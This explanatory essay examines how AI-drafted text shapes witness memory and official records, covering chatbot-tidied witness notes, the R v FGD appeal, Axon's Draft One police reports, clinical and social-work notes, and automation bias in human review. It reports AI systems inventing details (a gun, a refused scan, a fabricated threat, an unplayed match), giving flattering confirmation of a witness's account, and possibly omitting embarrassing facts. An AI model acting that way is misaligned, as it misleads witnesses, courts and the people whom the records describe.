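Carol believes every word of her account, so she isn't lying. A liar knows a different version and has to hide it, so a cross-examiner can look for slips or a motive, but Carol is hiding nothing. A witness who has forgotten a detail usually leaves a gap, so the detective knows to look elsewhere. In Carol's account, a false detail fills the gap. Werner, Kühnel and Markowitsch (2013), in *The Neuroscience of Face Processing and Identification in Eyewitnesses and Offenders*, point out that memory loss usually helps the culprit, whereas false memories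 can send innocent people to prison.

A witness can also repeat someone else's words even if their own memory hasn't changed. In January 2026, an insolvency judge in England caught a businessman receiving answers through smart glasses during cross-examination. According to 404 Media's *Witness Caught Using Smartglasses in Court Blames It All on ChatGPT*, he blamed ChatGPT when the voice of the person coaching him came out of his phone. The judge threw out his testimony, though the businessman may have remembered the facts accurately.

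### A true detail can contaminate too

Suppose the chatbot had left out the gun but had turned Carol's note "car door?" into a sentence about the man getting into a waiting car. Footage from across the road later shows a car pulling away with him in it. Carol tells the detective about the car, and she is right, but the footage is still his only evidence for it. Her report seems to be a second piece of evidence, but it no longer depends on what happened, so it can't help anyone find out what happened. She would have said the same thing if the man had run round the corner and a stranger had shut a car door.

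Her original note was weak but real evidence that she had heard something like a car door. The chatbot's sentence replaced it with a stronger claim that has no value as evidence.

The case is harder if reading about the car brings back a real memory of it. Part of her testimony would then be her own. But she would have to distinguish the revived memory from one she adopted from her reading, and people are bad at that when the two seem alike.

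### When two witnesses share a source

Agreement between witnesses is persuasive because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but this doesn't hold if one of them got the detail from the other. Psychologists call this kind of influence *memory conformity*. They usually study it by showing two people slightly different versions of a film while letting them think they saw the same one. The pair discuss the film and then recall it separately. If one person reports a detail shown only in the other's version, it must have come from the other person or from a guess.

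Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2021) used this method in *The intoxicated co-witness* and found that people who had discussed the film were more likely to report misleading details. In an earlier experiment, which Gabbert and colleagues describe in *Recounting a Common Experience*, 71% of witnesses who had talked to a partner reported something they could not have seen.

One witness's error can reach another without the two meeting. *Blame Conformity* points out that a police officer can tell one witness what another said, and cites real cases in which a fellow witness's error ended up in testimony. An AI summary of a case file could pass on an error in the same way.

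Talking to another witness also has benefits. *Recounting a Common Experience* reviews studies in which two witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony, apparently because they weeded out each other's mistakes. A witness who talks the event over with a chatbot risks losing her independence without being able to check her memory against that of someone else who saw the event.

The loss is easy to underestimate. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose Carol and Dev, who stood behind her in the queue, are each 80% likely to report a car if there was one and 10% likely if there wasn't. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. If the two witnesses are independent, their reports together have a ratio of 8 × 8 = 64.

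Now suppose that Carol sent Dev her tidied paragraph, and that there is a 40% chance that both simply adopt the AI's statement that there was a car, whatever happened. Otherwise they report independently, as before. Then

probability that both report a car, if there was one = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.784

probability that both report a car, if there wasn't = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.406

and the ratio is 0.784 ÷ 0.406, or about 1.9. Two independent witnesses would both report a car that wasn't there only once in 100 times. With the shared paragraph, they would do so about 41 times in 100.

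The table repeats the calculation for smaller risks. The last column shows how sure a person should be that there was a car after hearing both witnesses, if they thought beforehand that the chance was 50%.

| Chance that both adopt the AI's statement | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64 | 98% |
| 1% | 32 | 97% |
| 5% | 11 | 92% |
| 10% | 6.2 | 86% |
| 40% | 1.9 | 66% |

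Once the risk passes about 7%, the two witnesses together are weaker evidence than one witness who certainly never saw the paragraph. At 40%, Dev's report adds almost nothing to Carol's, since hers alone would also have a ratio of about 1.9.

All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how often two witnesses adopt the same AI error. Real witnesses may adopt part of a statement and resist the rest. The calculation also assumes that the AI system had no information about the car. If it had summarised the security footage, its statement would be some evidence, but the court should then watch the footage itself.

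### What a witness's confidence is worth

The detective could ask Carol how sure she is, but whether her answer would help depends largely on when he asks. Most of the evidence concerns police lineups, in which a witness looks for the culprit among several similar faces. Wixted and Mickes (2025) argue in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* that confidence is a good guide to accuracy when the lineup is fair, the officer running it doesn't know who the suspect is, and nobody has tested the witness's memory of that suspect before. Under those conditions, the accuracy of highly confident witnesses is often above 95%.

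In an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, 6,230 people saw a mock crime from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Some of them then viewed a lineup with all the faces shown at once and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half the lineups contained the culprit. The table shows how many people picked the suspect. For lineups without the culprit, the number who picked the innocent suspect is estimated as one-sixth of all the wrong choices.

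| Confidence | Picked the culprit | Picked an innocent suspect | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–60 | 262 | 65 | 80% |
| 70–80 | 219 | 20 | 92% |
| 90–100 | 414 | 9 | 98% |

Other researchers have found exceptions. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025), Moore, Zwemer and colleagues showed 1,055 children and adults a theft through virtual-reality headsets and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. Their result is weak evidence about adults, because too few adults were highly confident for the team to plot the relationship. They also list earlier studies in which confident adults were less than 95% accurate, for instance when they were far away or said they chose a face because it seemed familiar. Wixted and Mickes accept that the rule may fail when the view is extremely poor.

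Familiarity is unreliable evidence on a second test, because a witness who has already studied a man's photograph will find him familiar whether or not he committed the crime. Carol has a similar problem with the gun, which she has now read about several times and pictured at least once. In two studies of memory for pictures and other material, *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* reports that the vividness of a memory affected people's confidence more than their accuracy. If contamination gives a witness a vivid image, it probably makes her more confident too. Her confidence may still be some guide to her accuracy, though. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* notes that confidence still predicts accuracy under "semi-contaminated" testing, but less well.

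Confirming feedback can raise a witness's confidence without adding any information about the event. In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published experiments in which 352 people watched a security video of a gunman and then picked someone out of a set of photographs that did not include him, so all of them were wrong. The experimenters told some of them that they had identified the actual suspect. Those people later recalled having been more certain when they made their choice than people who received no feedback, and they also reported a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of him. Because the feedback inflated both their confidence and their account of the view, it creates a particular problem for a court that might use that account to check whether the confidence is justified.

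Carol gets this kind of feedback when a chatbot calls the gun a useful detail. Chan and colleagues' police chatbot gave it too when it told people that their answers matched the evidence. If the detective had asked Carol on the night of the robbery how sure she was, she might have said she never saw the man's hand. Ten days later, she may say she is certain and remember having been certain all along.

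Many jurors would find that certainty convincing. In the US survey *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, 37.1% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict someone. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* reviews mock trials in which people were less likely to believe witnesses who gave less detail, seemed less confident or were slightly inconsistent. A chatbot can make a witness's account more detailed and consistent, and make her more confident in it, without adding anything she saw.

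### Whether jurors act on false details

A juror may remember a false detail without letting it affect the verdict. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed three published datasets to separate three questions: whether false information enters people's memory, whether it changes their judgment, and whether they defer more to a judge than to an AI system.

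The false information in the original experiment came from scripted mock jurors, not from AI. The 275 participants read the transcript of a trial for an alleged sexual assault and then discussed it by text with two computer-controlled jurors. The transcript said that the complainant and the defendant had known each other for four weeks. Both jurors told some participants it was two weeks, which favoured the prosecution, and told others it was six weeks, which favoured the defence. In a third group, one juror said two weeks and the other said six. The script contained three other false details of this kind.

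Participants later said where they had come across each detail. Those who had heard the pro-prosecution falsehoods attributed 27% of the false details to the trial, compared with 13% in the pro-defence group and 16% in the mixed group. But the pro-prosecution and pro-defence groups changed their views of the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility by almost the same amount. The difference on Xie's combined measure was 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.29).

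The two groups heard falsehoods that pushed in opposite directions, so a large effect on judgment should have shown up, but a modest one could have gone undetected. The details were also rather minor. Whether two people have known each other for two weeks or six has little bearing on consent, so a juror could believe the wrong figure and have no reason to change the verdict. A detail such as a gun could matter more, because it can turn a robbery into an armed robbery.

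The result is even less reassuring about witnesses. A false detail affects a juror's decision only if the juror uses it, but the gun becomes evidence as soon as Carol reports it.

Xie examined the question about authority in two experiments on murder sentencing in Japan, where members of the public sit alongside judges. Participants (787 in the first experiment and 860 in the second) learned that an experienced judge and an AI system disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison. Mitigating facts, such as years of domestic violence by the victim, lowered participants' own sentences by 1.8 and 2.4 points on an eight-point scale. Switching whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison changed their sentences by only 0.04 and 0.24 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Xie could rule out even a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment,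 but not in the second.

No AI system analysed these cases; a recommendation was only labelled as coming from AI. Everyone also saw a judge disagree with that recommendation, so the experiments don't show how far an AI recommendation would sway people who saw no human opinion.

### Notes, records and hypnosis

Courts dealt with altered memory long before chatbots existed. Witnesses forget things before a trial, so most legal systems let them look at a document to refresh their memory. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, almost anything can be used for this. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1946 that a song, a scent or "even a past statement known to be false" might revive a memory. As a safeguard, the other side can usually inspect a document that the witness uses in court and ask about it. If the witness read it before testifying, the judge decides whether fairness requires letting the other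 side see it.

Under this rule, the document counts as a prompt and the testimony that follows counts as the witness's own memory. The misinformation experiments suggest that witnesses often can't tell what they remember from what they read. The rule also helps only if someone knows the document exists, and Carol's statement doesn't mention the chatbot.

English law is stricter about which documents a witness can use. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a witness can refresh her memory from a document she made or checked earlier if she says it records what she remembered then and that her memory was probably much better at that time. Carol could honestly say all of this about her paragraph, because she corrected the street name and believes the rest.

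A witness who still can't remember may be able to rely on the record itself. Americans call this *recorded recollection*. The witness must once have known the facts and must have made or adopted the record while they were fresh in her mind, and the record must accurately reflect what she knew. Carol's rough notes would probably qualify, but her paragraph should not, because she never knew that there was a gun. However, Carol is the main person who can vouch for the paragraph's accuracy.

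Hypnosis is the closest precedent for a conversation that changes a witness's memory. American police used it in the 1970s to help witnesses recall crimes, and courts then had to decide whether to admit the resulting testimony. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the US Supreme Court described three dangers. People under hypnosis become suggestible, they fill gaps with imagined details (the Court's word was "confabulate"), and they come away with great confidence in true and false memories alike, which makes cross-examination less effective.

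States disagreed about how to handle testimony refreshed by hypnosis. In 1981 New Jersey's supreme court allowed it if an independent professional had carried out the session, recorded it, and first taken down everything the witness already remembered. A year later, California's supreme court barred hypnotised witnesses from testifying about the events they had discussed under hypnosis. The state's legislature later let them testify about whatever they had recalled and recorded before hypnosis. In 2006 New Jersey gave up its safeguards and generally excluded the testimony.

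*Rock* shows how a complete ban can exclude testimony that supports a defendant's case. Vickie Rock was on trial for shooting her husband. After hypnosis, she remembered that her finger had not been on the trigger, and an expert found that the gun could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. The trial judge would not let her tell the jury what she had recalled under hypnosis. The Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not apply a blanket ban to a defendant's own testimony.

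A complete ban on testimony would be even harder to defend for witnesses who have used chatbots. Hypnosis was rare and someone had to arrange it, so lawyers generally knew when it had happened. More than a billion people use AI, and a witness may not think it worth mentioning that she asked a chatbot to tidy up her notes. California's later rule would be easier to adapt because it requires only a record made before the conversation.

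### A complainant who prepared with AI

An English court has heard the argument that AI use had tainted a witness. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* describes the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) as the first appellate decision on AI witness coaching in criminal proceedings. The case arose from a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. Partway through the trial, the judge ordered a download of the complainant's phone. It contained two documents, which included a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court.

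The summary's stated aim was to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". This was confirming feedback from a system that could not check the account. The law firm Dechert says an honest witness may unconsciously move towards a "stronger" version of events.

The defence argued that no cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from someone else's. The trial judge agreed that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and halted the case because he thought a fair trial was impossible. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The court did not find that the complainant's memory had changed, and nobody had tested this.

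The appeal judges gave two main reasons. First, only the complainant's answers in cross-examination could have been affected, because the complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, and had sent texts to friends at the time. Second, the jury could read the AI system's suggestions because they were in writing, whereas a human coach usually works in private.

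The first reason is stronger because an earlier account gives the jury something to compare with the later answers. A federal court in New York reasoned similarly about an expert witness in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025). He had asked ChatGPT how best to attach a tool's head to its handle, but only after finishing his report. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the court refused to exclude him because there was "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired his judgment. That case concerned an opinion rather than a memory, and other experts can check an opinion.

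The second reason is weaker than the judges suggest. They had the AI system's output but acknowledged that they did not know what the complainant had typed to get it. Without the prompts, a jury can't tell whether a detail in a suggested answer came from the complainant or from the AI system. If the complainant gives that answer in court, the match between the answer and the testimony proves little, because the AI system had based its summary on the complainant's account.

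The court also warned that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. That warning would have come too late for Carol, who used the chatbot before any detective had spoken to her. There is no earlier recorded interview to compare with her statement, only her rough notes.

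## Records that AI drafts and people sign

Carol used AI only for her own notes, but some police officers, doctors and social workers now produce *AI-drafted records*, which are official accounts that an AI system writes first and a person then approves.

Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account behind the outcome, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*. Errors in these reports therefore matter especially. The best-known AI product for writing them is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, and the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, produced more than 3,000 reports with it in four months, according to an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group.

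EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save officers significant time. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that they would not accept AI-drafted narratives for the time being.

### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Suppose that Sam, the first officer to reach the petrol station, records his conversation with the cashier on a body camera. If his department uses Draft One, the next steps follow Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026):

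1. When Sam stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later he can request a draft.
2. He chooses which recordings to use. He also enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge, whether he made an arrest, and how long the draft should be.
3. He can type or dictate extra details. Since the May revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software has also suggested details to add, based on the transcript.
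4. A language model turns this material into a narrative, by default in the first person, as if Sam had written it. It leaves marked blanks for information missing from the audio.
5. Sam edits the draft with the transcript beside it. He cannot submit the report until he has dealt with every blank.
6. He types his name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events".

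The model uses only the audio. If Sam saw the cashier's hands shaking but nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out unless he adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see aloud and to repeat back what people tell them. Describing things aloud helps later testimony, because the recording preserves Sam's observations from before he read any AI text. Repeating things back is riskier. If the cashier says "I thought he had a gun" and Sam replies "So he had a gun", the cashier hears a police officer state the guess as a fact.

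Police departments can choose to have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must find and remove. They can also choose to require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Text that fills a blank counts as a change, so in a 400-word draft an officer could meet a 10% minimum by adding 40 words of names, addresses and times, without checking any sentence the model wrote.

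An officer may not be able to check an AI-drafted report against the footage. When a department creates a new type of user account, Axon's software by default lets those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the video. Unless an administrator changes these permissions, they can compare a draft only with the transcript, which may contain the same mistake.

Until December 2025, the first draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to cause "disclosure headaches" for its customers. US departments can now keep the first draft, as some state laws require, but the setting is off by default. The software does not save intermediate edits or the details that officers type or dictate before the model writes the draft. So if a saved draft mentions a gun that is not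 in the transcript, a court may be unable to tell whether Sam dictated it or the model added it. The judges in *R v FGD* had a similar problem, because they could see the AI system's output but not the complainant's prompts.

### Errors in the drafts

In January 2026 an AI-drafted report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing at the scene, and the software treated the film's dialogue as part of the encounter, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). The error did little harm because nobody would believe it. But a different film might have caused a far more dangerous error, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* observes. For example, if a television behind the till were playing a crime drama,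 the software could add a gun to Sam's report.

An Australian test of Draft One on an old case produced an error that was much easier to believe. Fradella and White describe an October 2026 ABC News report that the draft claimed someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage found that the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". A reader might easily miss the error because a threat seems plausible when someone has a hidden gun.

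Smaller additions can matter too. In King County, an otherwise excellent report placed an officer at a scene who had never been there. The Federation of American Scientists also describes 2025 tests at Carnegie Mellon University in which an AI system received information indicating that nobody had taken an assault victim to a medical facility, but not why. The system wrote that the victim had refused to go. A defence lawyer could use that invented refusal to suggest that the injuries were minor.

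Some errors start in the transcript. Researchers at Northeastern University found that AI transcription of body-camera audio got most of the words right but struggled to track who was speaking. "I pushed him" is an admission if the suspect says it, but part of a self-defence account if the victim does. A model that works only from the transcript cannot check the audio to confirm who spoke.

Analysing the video too might prevent some of these errors, but general-purpose AI models have not done so reliably. In work presented in September 2026, Princeton University researchers tested 12 models on 185 hours of public police footage. The models had to recognise whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. On one-minute clips, the best were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police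 bodycam footage*. These figures do not describe Draft One, which does not use the video. The team did not test any commercial police products, and newer models have replaced some of those it tested, such as GPT-4.1.

Officers can also use an ordinary chatbot. In November 2025, US federal judge Sara Ellis criticised immigration agents for using ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports. She had seen footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a one-sentence description and several images and asking it for a narrative. She wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain the inaccuracies in their reports. She did not trace particular errors to ChatGPT, but a model given so little information has far more gaps to fill than one given a full transcript.

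Few researchers have compared AI-assisted reports with ordinary ones. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, judged 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI, but they rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

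This is fairly weak evidence. The ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, who could miss a plausible false detail. The reviewers also rated clarity, completeness, grammar and usefulness. If AI made no difference and the five ratings were independent, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one gap with a *p*-value of 0.038 or lower. The study found no reliable difference in overall quality.

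### From the record back to the officer's memory

Suppose the cashier told Sam "I thought he had a gun", but the draft reads "The cashier stated that the suspect had a gun". Sam reads the sentence half an hour after leaving the shop, sees nothing wrong with it and signs. A year later he rereads the report before testifying, as officers typically do, and tells the court that the cashier said the suspect had a gun.

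A lawyer who compares the officer's testimony with the report will find that they match, because both come from the same sentence of AI text. Fradella and White note that reports provide a baseline for assessing what officers say in court, but in this case the comparison cannot reveal the error.

Researchers have tested some parts of this loop. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI-generated report affects people's memory of a police incident. However, their participants had only read about the incident and had not been there.

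| Step | What the evidence covers |
| --- | --- |
| The draft contains an error | Documented cases and laboratory tests, but no general error rate |
| The officer leaves it in | A university exercise with experienced officers |
| The officer's memory shifts towards the draft | Experiments with other people, including those by Spearing and colleagues |
| The officer signs | A normal part of the process |
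| The officer rereads the report before court | Common practice, but no test of its effect with an AI error |
| The officer testifies to the error | No direct test |

Sam can read the draft while his memory is fresh, so he has a better chance than Carol of noticing an error. But if he misses it, he has plenty of time before a trial to forget where the detail came from. In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, some people forgot the source of a detail within two days.

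An officer who edits a draft may also remember less of the incident than one who writes the report from scratch. Writing from scratch requires recalling the incident, and early recall strengthens memory, as it did for Dando and Adam's participants. Checking a draft involves some recall too, so the officer probably loses only part of that benefit, but nobody seems to have measured the loss in police officers.

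The first-person style may make matters worse, because a sentence that begins "I observed" reads like Sam's own recollection. Departments can switch Draft One to the third person, which might help him remember that he did not write the text.

The prosecutor's file now contains two accounts of a gun, one from Carol and one from Sam. They never shared a text and they used different AI systems, but their errors have a common cause. Both systems tend to produce plausible text, and a gun is a plausible detail to add to a robbery. Two AI errors can therefore match without any contact between the witnesses, and a prosecutor could reasonably mistake the match for corroboration.

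### The case against AI drafts

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, uses "generative suspicion" for suspicion that rests on an AI-written narrative instead of an officer's own. He expects it to matter most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where police investigate little and hardly anyone looks beyond the report, which shapes the charge, the decision to detain someone before trial, and the plea bargain.

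Ferguson contrasts two views of what a police report is for. On the narrower view, it passes facts to prosecutors and courts, so a more complete draft is an improvement. On the broader view, it also holds the officer to account. An officer who must write down why he searched someone has to think about whether the law allowed it, and a supervisor can then check his reasons. An AI draft could weaken this discipline even if every fact in it were true. In *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a review of Ferguson's article, Fan (2025) finds the argument about the labour of authorship compelling.

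Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) points out in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024) that the footage and the officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If an AI system writes the report from the footage, a court has the footage and a summary of it, and the summary may also change what the officer remembers. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, Draft One can combine several officers' recordings in one draft, so an officer's report could include things that only a colleague heard.

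Stanley also shows how a true detail can mislead a court. Suppose Sam searches a car without good reason while his microphone picks up a passenger whispering about drugs. Sam did not hear the whisper, but the draft includes it. Whether the search was lawful depends largely on what Sam knew at the time, and the report makes it look as if he had grounds to search.

Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company that sells police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment, and could train its AI system to leave out embarrassing details. This argument is based on incentives, and outsiders would need the first drafts and the company's instructions to its model to test it.

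### What vendors and police reply

Police departments reply that the officer remains the author. A spokesperson for the police in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword that every report is "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said prosecutors never want an officer to testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't", according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2024) republished. The signature settles who is responsible, but an officer whose memory has changed will sincerely accept responsibility, so the signature does not show what the officer remembers.

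Axon also says it configures the model to stick to the facts. An executive told prosecutors that the company turns off "all the creativity". This probably reduces invention, just as lowering the temperature reduced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. But it cannot correct a transcript that attributes a sentence to the wrong person, and the problem in Heber City was that the software took the recorded dialogue too literally.

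One argument for AI drafts is that unaided officers also forget things and make mistakes. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) presents the argument that AI could reduce accidental omissions and delays, though it also warns of new problems. In the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*, a researcher who studied New York police footage said that recordings give a "far clearer picture" of officers' behaviour than written reports alone. The R Street Institute reports that Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma sergeant, called his AI draft "100% accurate" and said it was better than any report he could have written. He may well have been right, but someone who has just read a fluent account of an event is poorly placed to confirm its accuracy from memory.

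This reply shows that officers should use the footage at some point, but not that they should see an AI account of it before giving their own. The footage will be just as good an hour later, but the officer's independent memory may not be. Officers could first record what they remember, then use the footage to fill gaps and correct mistakes in a separate version.

Stanley proposes something similar. An officer would dictate an account, software would transcribe and tidy it, and the department would keep the audio. Draft One already lets officers work from their own narration without selecting any footage, but it does not store that narration, so the proposal would need only a modest change to the product. A language model could still add a gun while tidying the text, as Carol's chatbot did, but anyone could find the error by listening to the recording.

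Departments might give up only a small benefit. A 2024 trial with 85 officers and 755 reports found that Draft One did not make report-writing faster. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had similar trouble with Form One, Axon's newer tool for filling in forms. One officer wrote that errors made a form he used to complete in 30 seconds take three minutes, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

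### Clinical notes, social-work records and minutes

Other professions follow similar steps. An AI scribe transcribes a medical appointment and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. A social worker may ask a chatbot to turn case notes into a report, and an office may use software to write meeting minutes. The table shows typical differences between these records, though practice varies by country and organisation.

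| Record | Delay before approval | Does a recording survive? | Can the person described correct it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police report | Minutes to days | Often, at least for some months | Mainly through a lawyer, after a charge |
| Clinical note | Hours to days | Often not | Yes, if the patient reads it and asks |
| Social-work report | Days to weeks | Rarely | A parent may dispute it, but a young child cannot |
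| Minutes | Until the next meeting | Sometimes | Yes, if the person attended or sees a copy |

The errors in transcripts of police recordings could easily occur in a clinic. Stanley notes that speech-recognition software sometimes fabricates text and transcribes African American Vernacular English less accurately. If a husband and wife both talk during her appointment, a system that confuses speakers could attribute his chest pain to her. An error like the invented refusal in the Carnegie Mellon test could change "she did not have the scan" to "she declined the scan".

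A doctor who signs notes at the end of the day has to tell each appointment apart from perhaps 20 others, many of them similar. AI scribes may do little to change this. In a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which the ACLU of Oregon mentions, the scribes saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments but did not reduce after-hours work. The figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the doctors had chosen to take part.

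If the patient sues years later, the doctor may remember nothing about the appointment and rely entirely on the note. The doctor would then believe that the patient refused a scan, without remembering the refusal. The patient can help check the note, because she knows whether anyone offered her a scan. But if she first reads the note months later, she may trust it more than her own memory, since it seems to come from her doctor.

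In social work, the person most affected by a record may be unable to check it. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court case. The state's information commissioner found that the report contained inaccurate personal details and language that did not fit the worker's training, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. Those signs do not prove that anyone used it or that the reports were wrong. If a home visit was not recorded, a later reader can check a suspicious sentence only against the worker's notes and memory, and that memory may already have shifted towards the report.

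More people can correct minutes, since everyone at the meeting can object. Suppose the petrol station's managers discuss the robbery, one of them says "we could close at ten", and the software records a decision to close at ten. A manager who works the late shift will probably notice the error. The others may read the draft a week later, find it plausible and approve it, but their approval would not be independent evidence that the decision was made.

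## Whether human review catches the errors

Organisations that let AI systems draft their records mostly rely on *human review*, the requirement that a person check an AI output before anyone uses it. Many people call this keeping a human in the loop. The argument that this is enough has four premises:

1. The reviewer knows what happened.
2. The reviewer compares the output with that knowledge.
3. The reviewer notices where the two differ.
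4. The reviewer corrects the output.

If all four are true, the error never reaches the file. The ACLU (2024) accepts that officers would catch AI errors this way "in an ideal world". But the argument also assumes that reading the output doesn't change what the reviewer knows, and the misinformation effect is a good reason to doubt that.

### What the reviewer knows

Sam talked to the cashier, so he knows more about that conversation than anyone else who will read his report. But the draft turned her "I thought he had a gun" into a statement that the man had one. If Sam remembers that she mentioned a gun but has forgotten her exact words, he may find nothing to correct.

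Later reviewers know less about what happened. Sam's supervisor can check whether the report is complete and gives a lawful reason for each search, but she wasn't at the petrol station. She may not know that the report needs extra care, since the senior officers who judged Draft One reports could not identify them. According to *Generative Suspicion* in Criminal Legal News, some departments can't identify their own AI-drafted reports because officers pasted the drafts into the official ones.

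Reviewers with no first-hand knowledge can still look some things up, but they don't always do so. According to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in November 2025. Copilot's output referred to disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place, which anyone could have checked against a list of fixtures.

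### Accepting an answer without checking it

A reviewer may fail to use the facts even when they are available. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine despite contradictory information or without looking at that information.

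*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on simulated flights. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the gauges. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

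When asked, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. So a reviewer can know that a system makes mistakes and still accept them, which suggests that reminding Sam of AI errors would do little. According to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, a disclaimer did not change how much a biased AI-generated article influenced its readers, and Sim, Eiger and Kohno found no clear benefit from naming an AI system as the author of a summary.

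Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. AI drafts could likewise improve a police department's reports on average but make them worse wherever the draft is wrong.

Experts also make commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire while pilots were flying a simulator. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire.

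Doctors do something similar with language models. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in *NEJM Clinician*, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions as they diagnosed six fictitious patients. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group without errors and 73.3% in the group with them, according to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. As with the road-accident summaries, though, some of the gap is probably there because correct suggestions helped the first group.

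A follow-up trial suggests that automation bias can be reduced. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and those who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation scored higher. Three other language models produced the ratings. Other models can rate a diagnosis because they can assess the same symptoms, but they could not rate a sentence about what the cashier told Sam.

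### Errors that survive an edit

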